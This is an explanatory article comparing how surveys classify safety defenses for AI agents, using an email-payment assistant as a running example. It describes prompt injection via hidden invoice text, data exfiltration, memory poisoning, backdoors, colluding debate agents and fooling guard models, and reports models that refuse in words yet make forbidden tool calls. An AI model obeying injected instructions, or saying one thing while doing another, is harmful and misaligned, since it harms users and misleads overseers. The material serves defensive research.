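# How surveys classify alignment and safety techniques for AI agents

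## What these surveys sort, and how a classification can be checked

An AI agent is a system in which a language model plans, calls tools and acts in an environment over several steps, so it can book a flight, edit a file or move money as well as answer questions. Researchers have published scores of methods meant to keep agents from doing harm, whether because an outsider has tricked the agent or because the model has made a mistake. Since 2024, dozens of surveys (articles that review other people's papers) have sorted these methods into categories. Some surveys sort them by when a method acts, and others by where the threat comes from, by security mechanism, by layer of the system, or by the values and rules that an agent should follow.

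The agent surveys grew out of surveys of chatbot safety. In *Attacks, Defenses and Evaluations for LLM Conversation Safety*, Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2024) arranged chatbot defenses in three layers, with safety training at the core, system prompts and other guidance around it while the model runs, and filters on the outside. In *The Emerged Security and Privacy of LLM Agent*, He, Zhu and colleagues (2024) separated the threats an agent inherits from its language model, such as jailbreaks (prompts that get a model past its safety training), from threats that arise because the agent has tools and a knowledge base that attackers can corrupt. The literature then grew fast. For *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI*, Kim, Liu and colleagues (2026) reviewed 128 papers from 2023 to October 2025, 60 of them on defense methods. *A Survey on Agentic Security*, by Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues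 (2025), covers 274 papers, but that total includes work on agents that security teams use as tools, which is a separate subject. *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security* (2026) distinguishes surveys about securing agents from surveys about using them for security.

### The parts of an agent

A user asks an AI assistant to pay this week's invoices. The assistant can read the user's email, remember past sessions, and send messages or payments. Shahriar and colleagues model such a run as a loop of eight stages. The assistant parses the request, looks up which suppliers it has paid before, judges which emails are invoices, and plans an order of work. It then selects a tool, executes the payment, reads the bank's confirmation, and reviews its own work before going on. Simple agents skip some stages. Some stages can also repeat many times, so paying twelve invoices takes at least twelve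 rounds of selection, execution and observation.

The model processes text and selects the next step. Memory holds what the assistant keeps between steps and between sessions, such as the list of known suppliers. Tools are the functions the assistant uses to act. Kim and colleagues separate retrieval tools, which only fetch information (search the inbox), from execution tools, which change something (send the payment). The environment is whatever the tools can reach, here the mailbox, the user's files and the bank. The user sets the task. Other agents may also take part, such as a supplier's billing agent that answers questions about an invoice. The scaffold, which some sources call the harness, is the software around the model that supplies its memory, tools and control flow.

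Attackers can exploit most of these parts. In a prompt injection, an agent reads instructions hidden in content and follows them as if its user had given them. For example, an invoice might contain a line of white text telling the assistant to forward the user's bank statements to an outside address. The EchoLeak exploit did something similar to a production system. Kim and colleagues report that a malicious document in a company email caused sensitive data to flow to an attacker's server without any action by the user. An injection can also cause harm later. If the assistant saves the attacker's account number to memory as the supplier's new details, next month's payment will go to the wrong account too. A model that invents an account number can cause the same harm without an attacker.

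Surveys differ even on which components an agent has. He et al. name seven, including the agent's instructions and its "personality", and discuss the environment as something that threats affect. Kim et al. count the environment as a component. When a survey sorts methods by component, its categories therefore depend on which list it uses.

### Eleven families of methods

A method family is a group of safety methods that work the same way. The table lists eleven families and what each would do for the email assistant.

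| Method family | How it works | In the email assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Safety fine-tuning | Developers train the model further so that it refuses harmful requests or keeps to its original instructions | The model learns to ignore commands that arrive inside an email |
| Input and output guardrails | Separate checks inspect what enters or leaves the agent | One filter scans incoming mail for hidden instructions, another inspects each payment order |
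| Monitoring | A system watches inputs, outputs and intermediate steps for patterns that no single step reveals | An alert follows twenty small payments to one new account |
| Human approval | The agent pauses until a person decides | The user confirms any payment above a limit |
| Sandboxing and permissions | Restrictions outside the model limit which files, programs and services the agent can reach | The assistant can read the inbox but has no right to delete from it |
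| Information-flow control | The system labels data by origin or secrecy and blocks flows that the labels forbid | Text from a stranger's email cannot set the account number of a payment |
| Formal verification | A checker proves that a plan or action satisfies a precisely written rule | The checker rejects any plan that pays before matching the invoice to an order |
| Identity management | Credentials establish which agent is acting, and for whom | The bank accepts a short-lived token tied to this assistant and this user |
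| Memory checks | Tests screen what the agent stores and recalls | A supplier's "new bank details" do not enter memory without confirmation |
| Multi-agent cross-checking | Several agents review one another's work or vote | A second agent reads the invoice independently and compares the amount |
| Interpretability | Researchers examine the model's internal activations to learn what it is computing | A detector on the activations flags that the model is treating an email as a command |

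Privilege separation, which is closely related to sandboxing, splits an agent into parts with different permissions so that untrusted data cannot direct trusted actions. In the email assistant, one model might plan the payments without seeing the raw text of any message, while a second model reads the messages but has no access to the bank.

### Four tests of a taxonomy

A taxonomy is a set of categories with a rule for placing items in them. The eleven families are a convenient list rather than a taxonomy. "Safety fine-tuning" refers to a way of changing a model, "memory checks" refers to a part that needs protection, and a filter that guards memory belongs under two headings.

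Researchers in information systems and software engineering have set out further requirements for a taxonomy. In *An Update for Taxonomy Designers*, Kundisch, Muntermann and colleagues (2021) ask designers to declare a "meta-characteristic", the single perspective to which every category must relate. They add that there is no one right perspective. A taxonomy can sort defenses by when they act or by the part they protect, but one that switches between the two partway through its categories doesn't meet this requirement.

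Categories should also not overlap, and everything in scope should have a place. Kundisch and colleagues require both, or a justification for each dimension where the taxonomy falls short. In *A compendium and evaluation of taxonomy quality attributes*, Unterkalmsteiner and Abdeen (2023) call categories mutually exclusive when no object falls under more than one category of the same dimension. A mail filter can therefore count as "while the model runs" on a dimension of time and as "outside the model" on a dimension of place. To check completeness, they propose applying the taxonomy within its scope and counting the objects that fit nowhere. In security research, *Towards an Improved Taxonomy of Attacks related to Digital Identities* (2024) also lists completeness and mutual exclusivity among its criteria, along with replicability.

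Replicability, or reliability, means that people who apply the rule separately reach the same result. Unterkalmsteiner and Abdeen suggest standard statistics for it, such as kappa, which corrects raw agreement for luck:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of items on which two coders agree, and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance. Suppose the coders sort 20 papers into "guardrail" and "monitoring" and agree on 16, so $p_o$ is 0.8. If each coder puts half the papers in each category, $p_e$ is 0.5 and kappa is 0.6, which is lower than the raw agreement because kappa corrects for chance.

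Published taxonomies are often unclear on these matters. Among 160 information-systems articles that built a taxonomy, Kundisch and colleagues found 53% clear about their meta-characteristic, 48% about whether the categories exclude one another, and 37% about whether they cover everything. Reliability takes the most effort to test, because it requires several people who know the field and are willing to do the sorting. Unterkalmsteiner and Abdeen left it out when they compared six taxonomies because testing it would have taken too many resources. They also call a taxonomy "explanatory" if a user can infer an item's characteristics from its place in the taxonomy. For safety methods, the most useful characteristic to infer is whether the defense works.

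### Counting overlaps and gaps

Overlaps and gaps in a taxonomy can both be counted. An overlap, or double count, is a method or paper that the taxonomy places in two or more categories. A gap, or omission, is a method family that the taxonomy has no category for or that its scope rules exclude. Dividing the total number of category assignments by the number of papers gives the labels per paper, which measures the extent of double counting. A value of 1.0 means there is none.

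Suppose a survey sorts ten papers on email assistants into input checks, permissions and monitoring. Six papers describe one mechanism each, two per category. Three more combine an input filter with a permission rule and get both labels. The tenth studies the model's internal activations and fits no category. The category totals are then five, five and two, which makes twelve labels for nine classified papers, or 1.33 labels per paper. Using the sum of the totals as a paper count would therefore overstate the classified literature by a third. The tenth paper should be reported separately as an omission, because including it in the ratio hides some of the overlap by lowering the result to 1.2. Counted that way, a survey with one paper in two categories and one paper in none would have a ratio of 1.0, the same as a survey that gives every paper exactly one label.

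Real surveys can assign considerably more labels per paper than the invented one. Shahriar and colleagues sort 92 defense papers into ten strategies with 212 assignments, or 2.3 labels per paper, and state that the categories are not exclusive. Readers could tell this from the percentages alone, because the ten shares add up to about 230%. They range from 53.3% for monitoring by a second language model to 5.4% for defenses that keep changing their own configuration.

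Adding up the shares helps when a survey is less clear about whether its categories overlap. *On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives shares of 60% for filtering, 70% for runtime control and 35% for multi-agent strategies among its defense studies. These three of its six categories total 165%, so studies have an average of at least 1.65 labels each. The review explains that one study may use several mechanisms, but it also describes assigning papers to categories by their primary mechanism. If each study had only one primary label, the shares could not total more than 100%.

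Readers should check a survey's scope rules before calling an omission a fault. Kim and colleagues removed work on standalone models by hand. They also excluded attacks on model internals, such as model inversion, which recovers information about a model's training data, because they judged that putting the model in an agent does not fundamentally worsen these attacks. The lack of defenses against model inversion in their survey therefore follows from its stated scope.

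### Overlap inside a survey and disagreement between surveys

Two surveys can classify the same method differently even if each counts it only once. The number of labels per paper doesn't reveal this, since it could be 1.0 in both surveys. Kim and colleagues, for example, include memory data among the things that input guardrails inspect. *The Same Zero* (2026), a paper on what agent defenses guarantee, puts memory-level defenses in their own group, beside text-level and tool-level ones. Shahriar and colleagues place protection against memory poisoning under dataset sanitation. These classifications divide the same material differently, and a reader can translate between them. Two surveys contradict each other only if they apply the same rule to the same paper and get different answers, which is what the reliability test checks for, here with the survey authors as the coders.

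Overlap between a survey's categories may be deliberate, and much depends on whether the labels apply to mechanisms, whole systems or papers. The table of defenses in Kim and colleagues has mechanisms as its rows and existing systems as examples. Four systems, CaMeL, FIDES, PFI and ACE, appear under both information-flow control and privilege separation. An email assistant that tracked where each account number came from and kept its planning model away from raw messages would also appear under both. The two mechanisms remain distinct even though one system uses both. Kim and colleagues advise developers to combine several defenses rather than rely on one, and developers who follow this advice will keep building systems that fit more than one category.

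Putting every paper in one category also loses information. Shahriar and colleagues give each of the same 92 papers one label, based on where its primary defense intervenes. In 72 papers that defense acts before the agent starts reasoning, and in 20 it acts afterwards. They point out that this split cannot show how many defenses do both. A system that filtered incoming mail and also audited outgoing payments would be counted in only one group.

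## Sorting by training time, inference time and system-level control

Many papers sort safety methods into training-time methods, which train an agent's model to behave better; inference-time methods, which change how the trained model runs; and system-level controls, which restrict what the surrounding system can do. For the email assistant, a developer could fine-tune the model to ignore commands that arrive inside emails, add a warning about such commands to the model's instructions at the start of every run, or deny the assistant permission to pay any account that the user has not approved.

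Xu, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Context Injection*, write the first two options as equations. A model $M$ with weights $\theta$ (the numbers that training sets) turns an input $x$ into an output $y$. Training-time alignment replaces $\theta$ with new weights $\theta'$:

$$y = M(x;\theta')$$

Inference-time alignment keeps $\theta$ and puts a defender around the model. In the method that Xu and colleagues propose, the defender reads each request first. If it judges the request to be high-risk, it returns a refusal. Otherwise it writes a short risk report $R$ and places the report in front of the request:

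$$y' = \begin{cases} y_{\text{refusal}} & \text{if } \Phi(x)=1 \\ M(R \oplus x;\theta) & \text{if } \Phi(x)=0 \end{cases}$$

Here $\Phi(x)$ is the defender's verdict and $\oplus$ joins two texts. System-level control also leaves the weights $\theta$ unchanged. The model proposes an action $a$, and the system carries it out only if some rule $G$ allows it. Whether a method changes the weights therefore distinguishes training-time methods from the other two groups, but not inference-time methods from system-level controls. That second distinction depends on where a method is applied, and surveys differ on this.

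### How surveys draw the lines

The broadest classification of this kind covers a model's whole life cycle. *A Comprehensive Survey in LLM(-Agent) Full Stack Safety* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) sorts more than 900 papers into data preparation, pre-training, post-training, model editing and unlearning, and deployment. It places system-level controls under deployment, as one of four groups of defenses for a single model, alongside input preprocessing, output filtering and more robust prompts.

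Wang and colleagues also marked which stages 25 earlier surveys had covered. The five that dealt only with agents all covered deployment, but none covered training data, pre-training, editing or fine-tuning.

*Inference-Time Control for Trustworthy Large Language Models* (2026) starts where training ends. It sorts seven kinds of method into three tiers:

- External controls work around the model. They are context engineering (prompts, examples and retrieved documents), guardrails, and decoding strategies, which change the probabilities of the next word.
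- Internal manipulations work inside it. They are representation engineering, unlearning and pruning.
- System-level orchestration coordinates several models, for instance by having them debate or check one another's answers.

None of the seven categories covers sandboxes or permissions, although these are the usual examples of system-level control in agents. The preprint does discuss the popular formula that an agent is a model plus a harness, but its scope is wider because the formula leaves out methods that work inside the model.

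*A Survey on Training-free Alignment of Large Language Models* (Pan, Li and colleagues, 2025) divides inference more finely, into stages before, during and after decoding (the word-by-word generation of an answer). Prompts and input detectors are used before decoding, changes to hidden states or word probabilities are made during it, and filters or corrections are applied to the finished text. These stages suit a chatbot that gives one answer, but an agent decodes at every step, so a filter that cleans the output of one step may also prepare the input for the next.

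Other papers divide the stages differently. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) has four stages, adding checks before deployment and the analysis of logs and failures afterwards. *RSafe* (2025), a paper about a guard model, lists pre-training, post-training and inference, and puts "system-level guardrails" such as toxicity classifiers inside the inference stage. The phrase "system-level" covers classifiers in this paper and groups of cooperating models in another. *Toward a Safe Internet of Agents* (2025) contrasts alignment, which works through training, with guardrails, which impose external constraints, but then lists safety fine-tuning as the innermost guardrail layer.

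### Three yes-or-no questions

Much of this disagreement arises because the three-way split mixes two criteria. "Training time" and "inference time" describe when a method acts, while "system level" describes where it sits. A sandbox restricts an agent while its model is running, so it fits both the inference-time and system-level categories. Ng, Han and colleagues (2026) mix criteria in a similar way in *Agent Safety Should Be a Runtime Contract*. They say they classify runtime safeguards by timing, as preventive, detective, corrective or structural, but the structural category, which contains sandboxes and resource limits, describes how a safeguard is built.

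Three separate questions help classify each method: does it change the acting model's weights, does it act during a run, and does it sit outside the model? The third question needs a rule for prompts. In the table below, a safety prompt counts as inside the model because it works only if the model follows it, whereas a filter can block an email regardless of what the model does. *Inference-Time Control for Trustworthy Large Language Models* instead calls prompts external, because anyone can write one without access to the model's internals.

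| Changes the weights? | Acts during a run? | Outside the model? | Example | Name in the split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | No | Safety fine-tuning | Training-time |
| No | Yes | No | Safety prompt, activation steering | Inference-time |
| No | Yes | Yes | Sandbox, permission, human approval | System-level |
| No | No | No | Researchers inspect a model's activations before release | None |
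| No | No | Yes | Investigators study the logs after a failure | None |
| Yes | No | Yes | A separate classifier removes harmful examples from the fine-tuning data | None |
| Yes | Yes | No | A developer fine-tunes with a general prompt, then adds a safety prompt when the model runs | None |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | StruQ, which combines special training with a program that separates instructions from data | None |

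Three yes-or-no questions give eight combinations, and the split covers only three. Of the five it leaves out, inspecting a model before release and studying logs afterwards matter more than the rest, because both are ordinary safety work. The last two rows describe packages of mechanisms, and a survey could classify each mechanism separately. The data classifier is debatable, since it affects the weights only through the training that follows.

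Activation steering, in the second row, is the clearest case of a method that works inside the model and leaves its weights alone. Researchers record the model's internal state $h$ on two contrasting sets of prompts and take the difference between the two averages as a vector $v$. While the model runs, they add a multiple of that vector:

$$\tilde{h} = h + \alpha v$$

$\alpha$ sets the strength of the steering. *Inference-Time Control for Trustworthy Large Language Models* classifies steering as an inference-time method. Wang and colleagues' chapter on post-training mentions changes to the residual stream, the internal state that steering usually alters, in the same sentence as weight editing.

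A survey can rate methods on training and run time in separate columns, so that one method can count under both. *Bad company corrupts good morals* (Yu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) rates seven method families this way. Constitutional AI, which guides a model with a written set of principles, gets full marks for support during training and partial marks for support at run time. The table has no column for where in the system a method sits.

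### Guard models, unlearning and pruning

A guard model is a guardrail that is itself a trained model. The first question is only about the acting model, whose weights stay the same, so the answer is no even though the guard model is trained. The guard model works during a run and sits outside the agent, so the other two answers are yes, as they are for a sandbox.

That result is consistent, but it groups guard models with sandboxes, which work very differently. A guard model learns from examples and makes mistakes on inputs unlike them, and attackers can craft text to fool it. A rule that denies the assistant access to the bank doesn't depend on recognizing an attack. Ng and colleagues write that structural safeguards hold regardless of what the model does, while classifiers share some of the fragility of a trained model. A fourth question, whether any part of the method has learned from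 data, would separate guard models from sandboxes but double the number of combinations to sixteen.

Methods that train a helper model are also hard to place in the survey by Pan and colleagues. Their "training-free" methods include HarmAug, which trains a small guard model to imitate a large one, and Aligner, which trains a separate model to correct finished answers, so "training-free" must mean that the acting model needs no training. Yet in their experiments they use SafeDecoding as the example of a fine-tuning method. SafeDecoding trains an expert model on safety data, then uses it during generation to shift the original model's word probabilities. Xu and colleagues and *Inference-Time Control for Trustworthy Large Language Models* both treat it as an inference-time method. Perhaps Pan and colleagues counted it as fine-tuning because the expert is a fine-tuned copy of the protected model,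 but a reader can't tell this from the category names.

Unlearning poses a different problem because the name covers two kinds of method. Wang and colleagues group unlearning with model editing as ways to update a model's knowledge or parameters after training. In *Inference-Time Control for Trustworthy Large Language Models*, unlearning means suppressing unwanted knowledge during generation without rewriting the weights. One such method, GUARD, detects sensitive topics as the model writes and penalizes continuations that would reveal them. GUARD can be switched off, and the knowledge remains in the model. The preprint consistently classifies such methods under inference time, so that category does not include methods that delete knowledge from the weights.

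Pruning fits the preprint's scheme less well. To prune a model is to remove weights, neurons or larger parts of it. In the notation above, pruning individual weights multiplies $\theta$ by a mask $m$ of zeros and ones:

$$\theta' = m \odot \theta$$

This replaces $\theta$ with $\theta'$ before the model runs, just as fine-tuning does, so the answers are yes, no and no. The preprint acknowledges that most pruning methods for privacy alter the model before deployment, and that pruning to reduce bias is not a clear case of inference-time intervention. It describes one exception, SafePTR, which drops harmful tokens at certain layers while the model is processing them. Most of the category would belong under training time, if that label can cover weight changes made without training.

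The difference may matter to a developer because the damage from a permanent change can also be permanent. The preprint cites an experiment in which removing about 3% of a model's parameters, chosen from regions important for safety, sharply weakened its refusals. If a steering vector had the same effect, the developer could switch it off.

### Who can apply a method, and at what cost

Despite its gaps, the split helps developers see which techniques they can use and how easily they can update them. Fine-tuning requires access to the weights, training data and computing power. A company that uses someone else's model through a paid interface usually has no access to the weights, but it can write prompts, filter inputs and outputs, and restrict the agent's tools. Yu and colleagues rate all five of their purely run-time families, from input filters to human review, as easy to update, and fine-tuning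 as hard. If a new invoice scam appears, the email assistant's developer can add a filter rule the same day. Retraining the model would take longer and could affect how it handles other tasks.

The split between training time and inference time doesn't quite match who can apply a method. Pan and colleagues compared eight groups of training-free methods. The four that act before or after decoding work with closed models, while the four that act during decoding need hidden states, probabilities or other internals that closed models don't expose. The company with the paid interface therefore can't use some inference-time methods, just as it can't fine-tune. The third question, whether the method sits outside the model, predicts access better than the label "inference time" does, with prompts as the main exception.

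Run-time methods also slow agents down. Pan and colleagues give none of the eight groups a good mark for speed, because longer prompts, extra checks and changes to generation all add delay. Xu and colleagues therefore offer two versions of their defender. One is a guard model that reads the request once. The other is an agent that gathers evidence over several steps, which takes longer but handles disguised requests better.

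Safety methods can also make a model refuse harmless requests, and a method's category is a poor predictor of how often this happens. Pan and colleagues tested several methods on one older model, Llama 2 7B Chat, which refused 5% of harmless questions by default. SafeDecoding raised that to 54%. A method applied before decoding raised it to 16% and one applied after decoding raised it to 36%, while one applied during decoding lowered it to under 1%. The comparison between stages used only one method for each, so the stages can't be ranked from these results.

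### Safety training in chat and in agents

Training-time methods have a further limitation when the model becomes part of an agent. Developers have mostly trained and tested refusals in chat, and the refusals don't fully carry over. An early experiment, from February 2025, showed this by building an agent one piece at a time. Chiang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Why Are Web AI Agents More Vulnerable Than Standalone LLMs?*, gave GPT-4o ten harmful requests, three times each. As a plain chatbot it clearly refused all of them. The researchers then added parts of the scaffold of OpenHands, an open-source agent platform:

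| Setup | Clear refusals |
|---|---|
| Chatbot | 100% |
| The user's goal also appears in the system prompt | 93.3% |
| The model also chooses its actions one step at a time | 73.3% |
| The model also sees its past actions and the web pages | 53.3% |

The model's weights were the same throughout. In the last setup, the agent completed the harmful task in a third of the runs. Each setup had 30 runs, so the first drop amounts to two runs, and the individual drops are less certain than the overall one. Refusals are also an imperfect measure of harm. When the team moved the agent from mock websites to real ones, clear refusals fell by another 43.3 percentage points, but completed harmful actions also fell by 30 points because the agent struggled with the more complicated pages.

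Models newer than GPT-4o have shown the same gap. In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) tested six models that were at or near the frontier in early 2026, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. They gave each model simulated tools in fields such as finance and pharmaceuticals and collected 17,420 results. All six models sometimes refused a request in words but made the forbidden tool call anyway. This still happened in 219 cases when a system prompt told the models to check whether each action was authorized.

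Cartagena and Teixeira also tested a system-level control, a program that blocked forbidden tool calls and removed personal data from the results. All six models leaked less private information, but they attempted forbidden calls about as often as before. For the email assistant, a block on new accounts could stop a fraudulent payment without making the model less likely to attempt one. This supports keeping training and system-level control in separate categories, because training aims to change what the model attempts, while system-level control limits what an attempt can do.

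The size of the gap varies a lot between models. *Behavior Beyond Text* (Gupta, Saha and colleagues, October 2026) reported on five open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Each model received tools and requests matching the harmful ones it had refused in chat. Between 10% and 52% of these requests led to an unsafe tool call. The lowest figure, for Command R 7B, is less reassuring than it looks because the model used a tool on only 11% of harmful requests, and every time it did, the call was unsafe.

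Inference-time methods narrowed the gap in that study but did not close it. Adding safety reminders to the system prompt cut the rate from 25% to 3% in Gemma 3 27B, but only from 63% to 39% in Qwen3-14B. Steering the models along an internal direction associated with refusal nearly eliminated unsafe calls, but only when the steering was strong enough to also suppress harmless tool use or degrade the output. None of the five is a current frontier model, so the percentages may not apply to the strongest agents of late 2026.

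Two other papers support the same conclusion. *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (2026) compares identical prompts with and without tools, and finds that tool access causes failures in models that follow the rules in text. *HarnessRisk* (2026) reports on 14 combinations of model and harness, and finds that which models are safest depends on the harness. The result of safety training therefore depends partly on the harness, so a survey that files a method under training time should say whether the method was tested in chat or in an agent, and in which one.

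### Counting papers on each side

Researchers have published far more on training than on deployment-time safeguards, at least at the main machine-learning conferences. Ng and colleagues used four sets of keywords and five rules to classify the titles of all 28,560 papers that NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR accepted from 2023 to 2025. Of the papers they tagged as alignment, about 58–64% covered training-time work and about 5–8% covered deployment-time work, a ratio they put at between 8:1 and 12:1. Training-time papers outnumbered deployment-time papers at every conference in every year, although the margin varied.

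These figures are estimates based on paper titles. Some conference pages loaded only partially, so the team reported minimum counts and corrected ranges. A title search misses any paper whose title only names its system, and a paper about training a guard model could match keywords for either group. Together, the two groups cover 63–72% of the alignment papers, which leaves roughly a third in neither.

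The audit covered only papers accepted at three machine-learning conferences, so its ratio probably overstates the imbalance in the field as a whole. Ng and colleagues note that several well-known run-time systems, including NeMo Guardrails and Llama Guard, appeared mainly in technical reports, documentation and preprints. Security researchers also often publish at their own conferences. The ratio cannot be compared with Shahriar and colleagues' count of 92 defense papers, because that count divides defenses by whether they act before or after the agent starts reasoning.

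Ng and colleagues use the audit to argue that the field neglects run-time safeguards. Their other main evidence is a list of 52 publicly reported incidents. They judged that a working safeguard outside the model could have fully prevented 40 of these and partly prevented 11. They did not similarly assess how many incidents better training could have prevented, so the list suggests that system-level controls deserve more research but doesn't show how the two approaches compare.

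## Sorting by the source of the threat: model, tools, environment and users

Some surveys sort threats by source, meaning the part of the agent, or the outside party, from which a harm originates. Unlike a split between training time and run time, this shows a developer which part of an agent to protect. *A Survey on Trustworthy LLM Agents* (Yu, Meng and colleagues, 2025) uses six sources in its TrustAgent scheme. The sources inside the agent are the "brain" (the language model), memory and tools, and those outside it are other agents, the environment and the user.

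Yu and colleagues set out to cover attacks, defenses and evaluations for each source. They do so for the brain, memory, tools and other agents, but not for the environment or the user. The last column of the table counts the works they describe as defenses of each part.

| Part | Attacks | Types of defense | Works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain | Jailbreak, prompt injection, backdoor | Alignment, single-model filter, multi-agent shield | 14 |
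| Memory | Poisoning, privacy leakage, misuse | Detection, prompt modification, output intervention | 7 |
| Tools | Manipulation, abuse | No types, only individual systems | 2 |
| Other agents | Cooperative attack, infectious attack | Collaborative defense, topological defense | 8 |
| Environment | No separate list | No separate list | – |
| User | No list | No list | – |

A backdoor attack plants a hidden trigger during training that makes the model misbehave when it receives a certain input. Memory misuse spreads a harmful request over several messages so that no single one looks dangerous. Tool abuse uses an agent's tools to attack someone else, for example by breaking into a website. In an infectious attack, each agent passes a malicious message on to the next.

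### Defenses for each part

Alignment protects the brain by changing how the model itself behaves, through fine-tuning or new reward functions. A single-model filter is a separate model that checks the brain's inputs or outputs. Examples range from small classifiers to GuardAgent, an agent that writes and runs code to check another agent's plans. A multi-agent shield uses several models, which may debate an answer, review one another's work or take different roles in screening a request.

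Yu and colleagues sort these defenses by how many models do the protecting but sort attacks by how the attacker manipulates the model, so a reader who has identified an attack can't tell which type of defense to look under. They present none of the 14 brain defenses as a defense against backdoors, for instance, although backdoors are one of their three brain attacks. The three-column layout of attacks, defenses and evaluations makes that gap easy to miss.

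The memory defenses correspond more closely to the attacks. Detection removes harmful text from what the agent retrieves. One method groups the retrieved documents by their numerical representations to separate clean documents from suspicious ones, and another sets a threshold on the statistical distance between a document and the query. Prompt modification rewrites the user's query or adds a warning to it, mainly to stop the agent from revealing private data. Output intervention acts on the answer before the agent releases it. For example, RobustRAG produces a separate answer from each retrieved passage and combines the answers by their keywords, so a few poisoned passages have less influence.

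None of these types checks what the agent writes to memory. Yu and colleagues recommend that future defenses against poisoning keep malicious entries out of the database.

For tools, they call research on defenses "notably scarce" and describe two systems. GuardAgent checks planned actions, and AgentGuard looks for unsafe sequences of tool calls and writes constraints to prevent them. Both are also listed among the brain's filters, so no defense is unique to the tool category. GuardAgent appears a third time under the environment, as a way to protect medical data.

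Defenses against other agents are either collaborative or topological. In a collaborative defense, agents pool information to judge a response or an action. A topological defense treats the system as a graph, with agents as nodes and messages as edges, to limit how far an attack can spread. AutoDefense, a team of small models that screens requests to detect jailbreaks, appears both here and in the brain category.

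The four parts list 28 different works in 31 places, an average of 1.1 labels per paper, compared with 2.3 in Shahriar and colleagues' categories. Three systems appear in two parts each, including the only two defenses in the tool category.

The evaluations are uneven too. Yu and colleagues found many benchmarks for the brain, no systematic one for memory, and only a few early attempts to evaluate interactions between agents. AgentDojo, a test of prompt injection, appears under both the brain and the environment. The reference list includes both its preprint and its conference paper, so counting papers by reference number would count it twice.

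### Multi-agent debate

Debate is the clearest example of a defense that belongs to two of TrustAgent's categories. It appears under "brain" as a way to correct a model's reasoning and under "other agents" as a way to protect coordination, as in BlockAgents, where agents debate over several rounds and vote.

A debate has three stages, which Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *MADBench*, write as equations. First, each of $n$ agents proposes an answer to the same task $q$. In each later round $t$, every agent reads the others' previous responses and revises its own. In simplified notation:

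$$d_{i,t} = F_i(q,\, s_i,\, D_{t-1},\, E)$$

Here $d_{i,t}$ is agent $i$'s response in round $t$, which contains an answer, its reasoning and its evidence. $s_i$ holds the agent's instructions, $D_{t-1}$ the other agents' responses from the round before, and $E$ the workspace of files, emails and tools. After the last round, $T$, an orchestrator (the component that runs the debate) combines the responses into one output:

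$$y = C(q,\, d_{1,T},\, \dots,\, d_{n,T})$$

Suppose five agents read the same invoice and one follows a hidden instruction to change the account number. The other four can point out that the number doesn't match earlier payments. But the tricked agent also writes to them and may persuade them.

Liu and colleagues measured which effect is stronger, using 356 tasks, 3,958 test cases and agents that mostly ran on GPT-4o. For each attack they divided the rate of harm under debate by the rate for a single agent:

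$$AF = \frac{\text{rate under debate}}{\text{rate for a single agent}}$$

A value below 1 means that debate made the attack less effective, and a value above 1 means that debate made it more effective. When attackers planted false documents to produce wrong answers, the factor was 0.74. When they hid instructions in files or emails in a simulated workspace, debate made unauthorized reads and writes 1.2 to 3 times as common, depending on the attacker's goal. In one case, the user had authorized only a change of address and the hidden instruction asked only for an unauthorized file read, but the debating agents made an unauthorized payment. A single agent given the same instruction did not make the payment. Debate made unauthorized writes less common when attackers tried to cause them by tampering with a tool's description, with a factor of 0.58.

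Some of the amplification may come simply from having more agents with tools. The researchers counted a run as harmful if it contained even one unauthorized call. If each of $n$ agents independently makes such a call with probability $p$, the chance of at least one is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

If each of five agents independently has a 10% chance of being compromised, the chance that at least one is compromised is 41%. The agents in a real debate aren't independent, but the calculation shows why a debate is riskier when every agent can access the bank than when the agents can only read the invoice.

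The same researchers also had three of five agents collude on a wrong answer. The final answer became wrong on 28.3% of the tasks that the system had got right without an attack, but only 3.26% of the honest agents that began with a correct answer changed it. Most of the errors therefore probably arose when the orchestrator combined the answers, and a better rule for combining them might help more than further rounds of debate. In earlier work that Liu and colleagues cite, a single adversarial agent in a three-agent debate lowered accuracy by 10 to nearly 40 percentage points, so the risk depends heavily on the setup.

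### Sources, targets and scope

TrustAgent lists no attacks or defenses in its user section, although people who try to jailbreak an agent are usually its users. Yu and colleagues explain that most of the work in their other sections already concerns interaction with users, so they limit the user section to trust and transparency. In effect, they classify jailbreaks by their target, the brain, rather than by their source. They do the same with prompt injection, even when the instruction comes from a web page in the environment. The six parts therefore mix sources and targets.

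The environment section instead sorts examples by field of use, covering physical fields such as robotics, driving and industrial control, and digital ones such as networks, healthcare, finance and social media. Yu and colleagues chose this arrangement because they found the existing solutions too fragmented to divide into attacks and defenses. They also note that researchers tend to treat the environment as a static backdrop. A developer worried about malicious web pages will find little help in this section and has to look in the one on the brain.

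TrustAgent also excludes attacks that retrain a model to break its alignment, on the grounds that attackers typically can't change the weights of an agent's model. This is reasonable for an email assistant built on a company's closed model, but less convincing for open models, since anyone can download the weights, retrain them and publish the result. The exclusion also seems inconsistent with the survey's inclusion of backdoors, which attackers plant during training. One possible distinction is that an attacker can plant a backdoor by corrupting training data, without direct access to the weights. Because of this exclusion, TrustAgent has no category for methods that make a model hard to retrain.

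### Inputs, model or both

*Navigating the Risks* (Gan, Yang and colleagues, 2024) argues against sorting threats by part or by stage, because many threats cross the boundaries. In one example, private data leaks because a language model has memorized it, but the leak appears in the output. The paper also discusses goal hijacking, in which an attacker replaces the user's goal with another, often by prompt injection. The attack can start in a user's message or in an external database, but in both cases it reaches the model as an input.

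They therefore go back to what determines a model's output. In the notation of the previous section, $y = M(x;\theta)$, so a bad output can come from the input $x$, the model's weights $\theta$ or a combination of the two. This gives three sources:

| Source | Threats |
|---|---|
| Inputs | Adversarial examples, goal hijacking, model extraction, prompt leakage, jailbreaking |
| Model | Hallucination, memorization, bias |
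| Both | Backdoors, privacy leakage |

Gan and colleagues classify threats by both these sources and three types of harm. A threat to security or safety makes the output incorrect, a threat to privacy reveals private information, and an ethical threat makes the output, for instance, unfair but not incorrect. This separates the source of a threat from the type of harm, which TrustAgent's parts combine. It also clearly places harms without an attacker, such as an invented account number, under the model.

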